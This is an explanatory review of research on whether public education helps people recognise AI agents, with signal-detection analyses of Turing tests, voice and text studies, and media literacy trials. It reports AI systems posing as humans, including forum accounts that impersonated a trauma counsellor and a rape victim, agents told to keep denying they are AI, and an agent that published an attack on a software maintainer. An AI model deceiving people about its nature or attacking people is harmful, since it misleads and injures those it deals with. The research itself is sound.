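# Does public education help people tell when they are dealing with AI agents?

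## What does it mean to recognise an AI agent, and how is success measured?

An AI agent is an AI system that converses or acts over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation. Companies use agents to make sales calls, programmers let them contribute to software projects, and researchers have posted AI-written comments in online forums. Many agents write and speak well enough to pass for human, and some are undisclosed, meaning that their operators do not tell people they are dealing with an AI. One proposed answer is public education, that is, any teaching aimed at ordinary people, from school courses to short online lessons and awareness campaigns. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested it in many experiments, mostly with news stories, images and phishing emails, which try to trick readers into giving up passwords or money. Few have tested it on live conversation with AI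 agents.

Gooley (2026), in *Ai caught itself out*, a column for a local newspaper in New South Wales, described one such conversation. A caller with a woman's voice and a broad Australian accent rang about a solar battery enquiry Gooley had made almost six weeks earlier. When Gooley suggested a different time, Thursday afternoon, the caller read out an instruction to repeat and confirm the customer's preferred time, then did so. When Gooley asked whether it was an AI, it read out another instruction, to tell the truth if a customer asks, and answered yes. Gooley had dismissed slight suspicions early in the call, and thought that without the slip the AI could have gone unnoticed.

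### Three things to judge

A person on such a call has to judge whether the other party is an AI, who it acts for, and how much to rely on it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, the important question was whether the other party was an AI. The moderators' notice, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), reported that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there over several months. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to tell them.

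Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, had the opposite problem. In February 2026, Shambaugh turned down a code change from an account that Willison (2026), a software blogger, described as clearly using AI-generated work. The account's profile also had a row of crustacean emoji, which are associated with the agent software OpenClaw. The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In the series of posts that followed, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh expressed little doubt that an AI wrote the attack, but for days nobody claimed the agent and nobody could trace its owner. The operator eventually came forward, anonymously. Even then, Shambaugh could only estimate what had happened, and a later post on The Shamblog gave 75% odds that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed the attack and 5%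 that a human had been posing as an AI.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this gap as a problem of "traceable identity", the ability to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Traceable identity does not establish whether people should rely on the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) puts identity and reliability in separate documents. An identity credential establishes who is acting and with what delegated authority, and a "profile" sets out a limited claim about how reliable the agent is. An agent that really belongs to a bank may still quote the wrong interest rate, or quote the right one while steering the customer to a more expensive loan.

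People can know they are talking to an AI without knowing its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to change people's views on policy questions. Of the participants who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking with an AI chatbot. Yet telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive, so some of them apparently hadn't known its purpose. The broader aim is what researchers call calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability and the interests it serves justify.

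### What the teaching consists of

Experimenters have tested four broad kinds of public education. Media literacy teaching shows people how to find, judge and use information from media, often condensed into a short list of tips. Lateral reading means leaving a page to check other sources about who is behind it. Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of a manipulation technique to help them resist it later. Detection training uses cues, practice or feedback to teach people to tell AI-made content or AI partners from human ones.

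Only detection training directly addresses whether the other party is an AI. Lateral reading was designed to answer a question close to "whom does it act for?", though it is easier to look up the owner of a web page than the owner of a voice on the telephone. Inoculation mostly concerns reliance, since a pressure tactic is a reason for caution whoever uses it. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) point out in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* that inoculation usually teaches the tactics of misinformation, not the perceptual skill of spotting a fake, and that lateral reading takes time and mental effort. They were writing about images and text, and a caller waiting for an answer leaves even less time for lateral reading.

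### Sensitivity and bias

Counting only the AIs that people catch is a poor way to score a lesson in recognising them, because a person who calls everybody an AI catches every one. Counting all correct answers is better, but it can still hide a bias towards one answer. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) note in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* that two people can get the same score on a test of true and false claims when one believes everything and the other believes nothing.

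Signal detection theory measures people's ability to tell AIs from humans separately from their tendency to suspect that they are dealing with an AI. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. Here, AIs are the signal and humans are the noise. A hit is an AI called an AI, a miss is an AI called human, a false alarm is a human called an AI, and a correct rejection is a human called human. The hit rate is the share of AIs that people call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of humans that they call AI.

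The theory pictures each encounter as leaving an impression somewhere on a scale from "surely human" to "surely AI". AIs leave higher impressions on average, but both kinds scatter in a bell curve and the two curves overlap. The person sets a cut-off and answers "AI" to whatever lands above it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). At 0 the curves coincide and the person is guessing. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. Both come from the two rates:

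d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the curve's area below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from placing the midpoint between the two peaks at 0, so that the AI curve peaks at d'/2 and the human curve at −d'/2, with the cut-off at c. The hit rate is the share of the AI curve above the cut-off, so z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c. The false alarm rate is the share of the human curve above the cut-off, so z(false alarm rate) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c.

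When AIs are the signal, a positive c means that people lean towards answering "human", and a negative c means that they lean towards "AI". Some studies of news, such as the one by Gehle and colleagues, treat true stories as the signal, so a positive c means that people lean towards "false". A reader therefore has to check what counts as the signal before deciding whether a group was credulous or suspicious.

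In an invented example, a group of people calls 60% of AIs and 30% of humans "AI" before a lesson, and 75% of AIs and 46% of humans "AI" after it.

| Invented example | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| AIs called AI (hit rate) | 60% | 75% |
| Humans called AI (false alarm rate) | 30% | 46% |
| Correct answers, even mix of AIs and humans | 65% | 64.5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.78 | 0.77 |
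| Response bias (c) | 0.14 | −0.29 |

The hit rate alone is misleading here, because after the lesson people catch 15 more AIs in every hundred but also mistake 16 more humans in every hundred for AIs. Sensitivity is practically unchanged, at 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.777 before the lesson and 0.674 − (−0.100) = 0.774 after. The group has become more willing to judge that something is an AI, without getting better at telling AIs from people.

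Whether that does harm depends on how common AIs are, which the even mix of AIs and humans hides. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 callers are AIs. The lesson then raises the number of AIs caught from 60 to 75, and the number of humans wrongly accused from 270 to 414. If 900 are AIs, the same lesson raises the number of correct answers from 610 to 729. More suspicion can thus help people who are too trusting for their surroundings. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue similarly in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that an intervention against misinformation may work without raising sensitivity if poor sensitivity was never the problem. But they insist that it should never lower sensitivity, and that researchers must test it on true items as well as false ones to find out.

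Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put undisclosed AI agents into small text-chat teams and afterwards asked 786 untrained people whether each teammate had been a human or an AI. People called 31.7% of the AIs and 27.6% of the humans "AI", which gives a d' of 0.117, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. By the formula above, c is about 0.54, a marked tendency not to answer "AI". Part of that tendency comes from "not sure" answers, which count here as not calling the teammate an AI. Leaving them out lowers c to about 0.38 and hardly changes d'.

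The closest real evidence on the effect of a lesson comes from a study of portraits, so it applies to conversation only by analogy. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) showed 184 people 32 faces, half of them AI-made, and halfway through taught about half the group to check ears, eyes, hair and other features for flaws. The trained people went from catching 57% of the synthetic faces to catching 79%, but their accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%. Calculated from these averages, d' rose from about 0.94 to 1.15, a modest gain in skill, while c fell from about 0.30 to −0.24, so the lesson mostly shifted the cut-off, making people readier to call a face synthetic. Research on inoculation against misinformation is divided over whether training improves discrimination or mainly shifts the cut-off. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found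 that games made players readier to call any story false, while Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, found better discrimination.

### Effect sizes, control groups and delayed tests

Studies that compare a trained group with an untrained one often report the gap as an effect size, written d or g. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (g adds a small correction for small samples). It should not be confused with d', which measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart.

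If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (d) can be converted into the share of untrained people whom the average trained person outscores. That share is 50% at d = 0, about 61% at d = 0.27 and about 73% at d = 0.60. The advantage at d = 0.27 is real but too small to notice by watching two people at work.

The measured effect of training depends on which score is used. In the face experiment, the trained group's overall accuracy was 2.79 percentage points higher than the untrained group's (d about 0.26), a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.08). On synthetic faces alone, d is about 1.24, which would put the average trained person ahead of 89% of untrained people. On real faces alone, d is about −0.79, meaning the trained group did worse. Reporting only the result for synthetic faces would be accurate but misleading.

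The untrained group matters because people's answers change for reasons that have nothing to do with the lesson. They get used to the task, the second batch of items may be easier, and being asked "was that an AI?" puts them on their guard. Rehman and colleagues gave their control group a five-minute coffee break instead of the training, and its accuracy barely changed, from 68.1% to 68.3%. So the shift among the trained people came from the training. Control groups also show how much error the measurement contains. In the persuasion experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label reported afterwards that they had seen one. Without that group, a researcher might have attributed every such report among people who were shown the label to the label itself.

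Testing people straight after a lesson also has a weakness, because the cues are fresh in their minds and they have a strong hint about what to look for. An AI agent may call them weeks later, when they are busy with something else. Geissler and colleagues note that research on misinformation interventions has mostly measured immediate effects. In their own experiment on AI-made images, 1,200 Americans either took one of five short lessons or served as untrained controls. Everyone sorted one set of images immediately and a different set two weeks later, so they could not score well by remembering the pictures. Half started with one set and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for forgetting.

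## How well do people recognise an AI without any training?

How much a lesson can help depends on how well people do without one. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people hold a live conversation and then say whether the other party was an AI. Most of these use typed chat. Research on voices is growing, but much of it uses recordings.

### Live text chat

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time. Both try to pass as the human, and the judge has to pick one. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants judged in some rounds and played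 the human in others. Judges saw the two chats side by side and had up to five minutes per game. A typical game lasted just over four minutes and eight messages.

The machine was one of four systems. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B are large language models, which generate text based on the conversation so far and a prompt, the written instructions an operator gives them. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows fixed rules, was included to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. The plain prompt contained an explanation that the model was in a Turing test, an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, and some background such as recent news. The persona prompt also included a description of the human to imitate, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human.

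| AI system | Prompt | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges guessing at random would mistake the AI for the human half the time. They mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 73% of games, but made that mistake in only 36% of games when it had the plain prompt. The students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but even they usually chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student.

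Picking one of two chats also removes response bias, since a judge who suspects everybody still has to call one of them human. The results can be converted into d'. The judge has two impressions to compare, and the difference between them averages d' and has a standard deviation of √2, so:

d' = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

This gives a d' of about 1.0 for ELIZA, 0.5 for GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt and −0.9 for GPT-4.5 with the persona. A negative d' means judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each chat with their own idea of how humans and AIs behave, and that the persona fitted their idea of a human better than many real people did.

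Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and extended the games from five minutes to 15. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona prompt. The typical conversation ran to 22 messages, but the extra time didn't help judges identify the language models. They still picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. They picked ELIZA in only 17%, so they were paying attention.

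A persona has not always worked so well. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier online game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats with a stranger or a bot. Its designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, yet players were right 60% of the time when their partner was a bot. Di Maio and colleagues also ran their own test in group chats of four. People sometimes mistook the AIs for humans, but 17 human participants are too few to give a useful rate.

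Judges in a Turing test know that an AI is present, but most people on a forum or in a work chat have no such warning. Yan and colleagues came closer to that situation by telling participants only that they would be working online with other participants. After ten minutes of group discussion, people identified the AIs as AI hardly more often than they misidentified humans as AI. The agents' prompts told them to use casual language, contractions and occasional mistakes, and to keep pretending to be human if anybody asked. The agents also posted at irregular intervals and sent no more than three messages in a row, and none of this required retraining a model.

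Participants seemed to notice a slight difference, rating the AIs 5.10 on average and the humans 5.40 on a seven-point scale of humanness. But this hardly affected their answers when they had to say which was which. In groups of two humans and one AI, d' (0 means no ability to tell them apart) was 0.02 when the AI tended to disagree with the others and −0.07 when it was supportive.

Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on features of the same chats, such as word choice and timing. It identified the AI in 95.3% of the groups with one AI and two humans, compared with the third expected from guessing. The chats therefore contained evidence that people missed and might be taught to notice. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, though, because the model had learned from labelled examples of the same agents, and it might do worse on agents with different prompts.

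*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found much the same in online discussions, where participants could not reliably tell which ones included AIs. Some of the AIs had a persona and talked about their own experiences, while others were generic and relied more on asking questions.

### Written messages

Readers of a finished text can take their time but can't ask questions. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people to label 500 texts in ten genres, half written by humans and half by language models. People were right about 59% of the time and were slightly biased towards answering "human". They did better on factual texts and formats with a set structure than on more complex genres, and their accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the text. The learning effect from practice was only 0.1 to 0.2%. Two automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy on the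 same texts.

Recognising AI-written text gets harder as models improve. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026, *Beyond pass or fail*) tested 3,824 people on short written answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each person saw one human answer and one AI answer to the same story. Some had to find the AI's answer and others the human's. When GPT-4 had written the AI answers, d' (a measure of how well people tell the two apart, where 0 is chance) was 1.36 for people looking for the AI and 1.10 for people looking for the human. With GPT-5 it dropped to 0.77 and 0.27. People still did better than chance, but only slightly when they were looking for the human.

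GPT-5's answers were more like human ones than GPT-4's, but not by enough to explain the whole drop in people's ability to recognise them. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5, acting as a judge, reached a d' of about 2. As in the group chats, people failed to use much of the available evidence.

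All these participants had been asked to look for an AI, but in everyday life people may never wonder whether they are dealing with one. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar tested this with 647 and 654 American adults. Participants read messages such as a thank-you email from a friend, a job application from a nanny or, in the second experiment, a dating profile. The researchers told one group that the sender had written the message alone, a second that an AI chatbot had written it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about how the message was written, as is normal with email.

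In Zhu and Molnar's study, readers judged the sender harshly when they knew an AI had written the message. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote it rated the sender as favourably as those who knew a human had. Even readers told that it might be AI-written gave ratings much closer to the human group's than to the AI group's. Zhu and Molnar measured impressions of the sender, not recognition, and used imaginary messages with nothing at stake. Still, the results suggest that experiments that ask people whether a message came from an AI overstate how often they would notice on their own, because the question prompts a suspicion that most readers wouldn't otherwise have.

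### Voices

People have been better at recognising AI speech, at least when listening to a conversation they weren't part of. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking for 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech systems, including voice versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker in each recording was human. Listeners took the AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real humans as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had tried to make the systems seem human, for example by giving them a role to play and telling them not to mention being AIs, and had discarded recordings in which a system gave itself away. The systems made sense and remembered what had been said, but their rhythm and emotional expression were poor.

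A direct comparison also makes synthetic speech easier to notice. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, played listeners the same line from a customer-service call in a synthetic voice and in an actor's voice. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human-sounding in only 19% of trials. But they preferred it as the voice to talk to in 36% of trials, and in 49% for the most popular system, so sounding less human did not always put them off. Customers on a real call hear only one voice, so they cannot make this comparison.

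People do worse when they judge one clip at a time. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game, covering 138 speech systems. Players could replay each clip as often as they liked. They correctly identified 71.2% of the synthetic clips and 64.1% of the real ones, compared with 72.9% and 72.7% in a 2021 version of the game.

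Signal detection theory suggests that listeners have become worse at telling real speech from synthetic speech, whereas Müller and Choong conclude that they have become more suspicious of real speech without getting worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. Calculated from those percentages, d', which measures how well listeners tell the two apart, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, while response bias moved only from 0 to −0.10. If listeners had simply become quicker to say "fake", they would have caught about 80% of the fakes at the new false alarm rate, but they caught 71%. Part of the change may be due to the clips, since the newer game used different recordings and many more systems. Commercial voices, which anybody can rent, were the hardest to detect, at 61.3%.

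People also struggle to recognise copies of a particular person's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice only about 60% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes from these and other studies that unaided listening is unreliable. However, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that clones do not yet seem more human than real people, as AI-generated faces did in earlier research and GPT-4.5 did in typed chat.

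Context can greatly change people's guesses. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call made by either an AI voice or a human. Listeners identified roughly 70% of the AI voices as AI, but they recognised only 24% to 46% of the human callers as human, so much of their apparent success came from a tendency to label any caller as AI. Suspecting a voice also did not ensure that people were safe from the scam. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might do what the caller asked, and the best predictor of this was how persuasive they found the caller.

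In a much smaller study that also used scam calls, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people classified 16 clips as human or AI. They were right only 37.5% of the time, often with moderate or high confidence. The exact figure means little because the study had so few listeners and only two human speakers.

Live speech matters most for AI agents, but it has the least evidence. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people held a video call with an AI agent without being told it was one. Some said afterwards that they had realised within ten seconds, because of the agent's face or its delays. Others said they took up to a minute, and some never realised. The researchers asked only after revealing that the partner had been an AI, so people may have overestimated how early they knew. The experiment also had no human partners for comparison, so it can't show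 how often people would have suspected a real person of being an AI.

Reports from outside the laboratory describe similar delays. According to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), a radio host in Brisbane took several minutes to realise that a caller named "Daniel", who wanted to talk about selling property, was an AI. The call came shortly before a live broadcast, so the host was presumably distracted.

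### Does knowing about AI help?

Teaching people about AI would look promising if those who already know more about it were better at recognising it, but in typed chat there is little sign that they are. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and either their knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots, in the short games or the long ones. Yan and colleagues compared 349 participants' scores on a test of AI literacy with their individual d' and found a correlation of 0.075, on a scale where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.03 to 0.18. But each participant judged only two teammates, which makes individual d' a very rough measure that can hide a real link. The result therefore rules out little more than a link strong enough to show up with two judgments per person.

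Results are mixed on whether experience with AI helps people recognise its writing and speech. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but not GPT-4's or the human's. The scam-call listeners who often used AI were no better at identifying AI voices than those who never did. But in the study by Li and colleagues, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger listeners in that study also did better, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Experience may help most when the AI has a flaw that listeners can learn to hear, such as stilted rhythm.

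Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people more watchful either. Molnar told Dolan the biggest surprise was that people who often send AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing so.

### How much depends on the operator

An AI that makes no effort to hide is usually easy to recognise. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no prompt at all would fail the Turing test for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, 98% of the people who saw no label knew they had been talking with a chatbot. Jones and Bergen's plain prompt told the model to pass as human. Judges recognised the human in 64% of the games with GPT-4.5 under that prompt, and they would probably have done better against the model as it normally behaves.

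People lose their advantage once the operator describes a convincing character for the AI to play. The same model's results differed by 37 percentage points between the plain prompt and the persona prompt, more than any two models differed with the same prompt. Writing such a prompt takes little skill or money. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans. Bergen added that the models were less good at working out for themselves how to seem human. The operator has to do that, but can reuse a prompt that works.

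How hard it is to recognise an AI depends heavily on whether its operator wants to hide it. A company may have no reason to hide that its booking assistant is an AI, while a scammer or someone running fake forum accounts has a strong reason to hide their use of one. People are therefore likely to be worst at recognising AIs when the danger of deception is greatest.

Designing an AI to seem human doesn't always work, because the system must also be capable of it. The bots in "Human or Not?" had backstories and used slang, but players still caught more than half of them. Listeners also recognised most of the speech systems that Li and colleagues tested in 2025, although these had been given human roles. AI voices may be at an earlier stage than AI text. The fall in d' from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggests that newer models are becoming harder to recognise in writing. Most of the systems in these experiments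 date from 2025 or earlier, so people today may well do worse than these figures suggest. Lessons that help people recognise an AI with its ordinary manner may help much less when the AI has a persona, so experiments on training need to include both.

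## Does media literacy teaching improve people's judgement of what they read online?

Researchers have tested media literacy teaching mostly on headlines, social media posts and news stories, so the findings apply to AI agents only by analogy. But they give a good idea of how much a lesson improves ordinary people's judgement of what they read online, and how much smaller that improvement can be outside the laboratory.

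### What a lesson contains

Probably the most widely distributed media literacy lesson is Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", which the company put at the top of users' news feeds in 14 countries in April 2017. One of the ten tips in the American version was to be sceptical of headlines that make shocking claims. Guess and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind the tips in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. People scrolling through a news feed can't research every story, so they rely on shortcuts, such as whether a headline is easy to take in or feels familiar. The tips offer better shortcuts that take hardly any more time.

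School courses go further. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) describe a course they ran for teenagers in Bihar, India's poorest state, with four 90-minute classes held two or three weeks apart and homework in between. The first class explained what misinformation is and the harm it does. The second covered biases, including the habit of favouring information that fits what you already believe. Students then learned to judge sources, check claims and decide what was worth sharing, using tools such as reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared. In the last class, they practised talking to relatives by acting out a family dinner, with one student playing a parent who had shared misinformation and another playing the child who had to respond.

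Most lessons that researchers have tested teach only how to spot signs of false information, such as faulty logic or emotional manipulation. This was true of 66 of the 80 experiments that Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*. Another 13 also taught how misinformation affects people and society. The review uses "media literacy" broadly, and at least half of the experiments they reviewed tested inoculation.

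### Average effects

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. The overall effect size was 0.60. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) pools 33 studies with 36,256 participants. An older meta-analysis by Jeong and colleagues (2012) covered 51 interventions. According to The Communication Initiative's *Media and Information Literacy*, the interventions increased people's knowledge and criticism of the media and their awareness of its influence.

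The last column of the table gives the share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Effect size | Untrained people outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Jia and Yu | All outcomes together | 0.60 | 73% |
| Huang, Jia and Yu | Belief in misinformation | 0.27 | 61% |
| Huang, Jia and Yu | Discernment (rating true items above false ones) | 0.76 | 78% |
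| Huang, Jia and Yu | Sharing misinformation | 1.04 | 85% |
| Lu and colleagues | Judging the credibility of fake news | 0.53 | 70% |
| Jeong and colleagues | All outcomes together | 0.37 | 64% |

The figure for sharing is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because people can share fewer false stories by sharing less of everything. *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in Malaysia where this seems to have happened. People who spent at least two minutes on a media literacy website became less likely to share news, whether fake or genuine, but no better at identifying fake news.

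Ratings of fake news alone, like hit rates, can improve because people have become more doubtful of everything. Droog and colleagues found that people got better at judging false information in 40 of 51 results. Only 19 results covered true information, and people got worse at recognising it as true in ten of them. Discernment, which takes both true and false items into account, improved in nine of the 11 results that measured it. So the teaching probably helps people tell true from false, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them doubt false stories.

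### Results from large and field trials

Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news in an online survey of 4,907 Americans shortly after the 2018 midterm elections. A random subset saw the tips, and everyone rated the accuracy of headlines on a four-point scale. The tips lowered ratings of false headlines by about 0.2 points and ratings of mainstream headlines by about 0.05. The gap between the two, which measures discernment, grew by 0.146 points. That is a 26.5% improvement, but the percentage is large only because the gap started at about 0.55 points. The share of people who believed a false headline fell from 32% to 24%.

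The tips lowered ratings of false headlines by an effect size of 0.20, which Guess and colleagues found was the largest effect on such ratings in a randomised media literacy experiment up to then. The practical gain is smaller because Americans get most of their news from mainstream outlets. Using records of the websites people visited, the researchers estimated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judged correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%.

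In India, Guess and colleagues tested six adapted tips on two groups. Among 3,273 people online, most of them graduates, belief in false headlines fell from 49% to 44%, an effect size of 0.11, but belief in true headlines also fell, from 63% to 60%. The tips had no detectable effect among 3,744 people in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, where interviewers went through the tips and headlines face to face and only 11% of participants used WhatsApp.

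One reason for the weak results is that many people didn't absorb the tips. About 66% of the Americans who received them could answer questions about them afterwards, compared with only 28% of the online participants in India. Among the Americans who had absorbed the tips, ratings of false headlines fell by an estimated 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 among all the Americans who received them.

In one trial, teaching people in person didn't improve their judgement on average. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested an hour-long session with 1,224 people in Gaya, Bihar, before India's 2019 election. Trainers visited people at home, taught them ways to verify information and had them practise on four false stories. Two weeks later, the trained people were no better than a control group at telling true stories from false ones.

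Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) report in *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation in the Global South?* that this average combines opposite effects. The session helped people who didn't support the governing party, the BJP, to identify false stories, but made BJP supporters worse at identifying them, especially when the stories favoured their party. Apparently, learning how to check stories doesn't make people want to check the ones they like.

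Blair and colleagues also describe a trial by Ali and Qazi (2023) with 750 people from low- and middle-income households in Pakistan. A three-minute video about fake news had no effect by itself. When trainers added personal feedback on news stories that people had rated earlier, discernment improved only among men and people with good digital skills. In another trial, Arechar and colleagues (2023) gave four of Facebook's tips to people in 16 countries. The tips helped in some richer countries but had no effect in the poorer ones.

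Two more recent trials had better results, though both effects were modest. In the larger, *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar and colleagues enrolled 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages in Bihar and randomly assigned half the villages to a course on misinformation. Students in the other villages took conversational English classes, so that both groups spent time with a teacher and classmates. A state agency offered both courses, with a certificate at the end.

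In the weeks after the last class, students who had taken the misinformation course scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on discernment. Only two of the eight health stories in the test had come up in class, so the students were not just remembering the answers. Four months later the gain was 0.26, and the students were also better at judging political news, which the course hadn't covered. The estimate includes students who missed classes, and the average student attended about three of the four.

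The course had less effect on what students did. The researchers offered them a lottery in which they could choose to win a subscription to a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" who would correct false stories in their community. The course made no difference on average to these two measures combined, although boys became more willing to take part.

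The researchers recruited the misinformation teachers and the English teachers separately, so some of the gain may be due to better teachers. All the students also came from households that had already shown interest in a free government course, and less willing students might learn less.

The other trial took place in Hungary, and *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024) reports its results after four weeks. Discernment was higher in the trained group (effect size 0.21), and ratings of real political news hadn't changed. A second analysis compared how well the data fitted an effect and no effect. It supported the fall in belief in false news, by about 9 to 1, but not the gain in discernment.

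### Why the averages are larger than most field results

The averages come mostly from tests taken straight after the lesson, as in 65 of the 80 experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed. Badrinathan waited two weeks before testing participants. In the American test of Facebook's tips, only about a third of the gain in discernment remained after roughly three weeks.

Participants also know that they are supposed to judge accuracy, because the researchers ask them to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), a meta-analysis of studies with 194,438 participants from 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, with an effect size of 1.12. Most people therefore seem able to recognise false stories when asked to judge them, or at least the kind that fact-checkers have already exposed. They may fall for such stories in daily life because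 they aren't thinking about accuracy or don't want to. Field trials also ask people to rate stories, so even their modest results may overstate how much teaching helps when nobody asks.

Participants in a study by Yan and colleagues did no better than guessing when asked directly which of their teammates were AIs. Reminding people to pay attention may help them use a skill they already have, as with false news, but it can't teach them to recognise AI agents if they don't know how.

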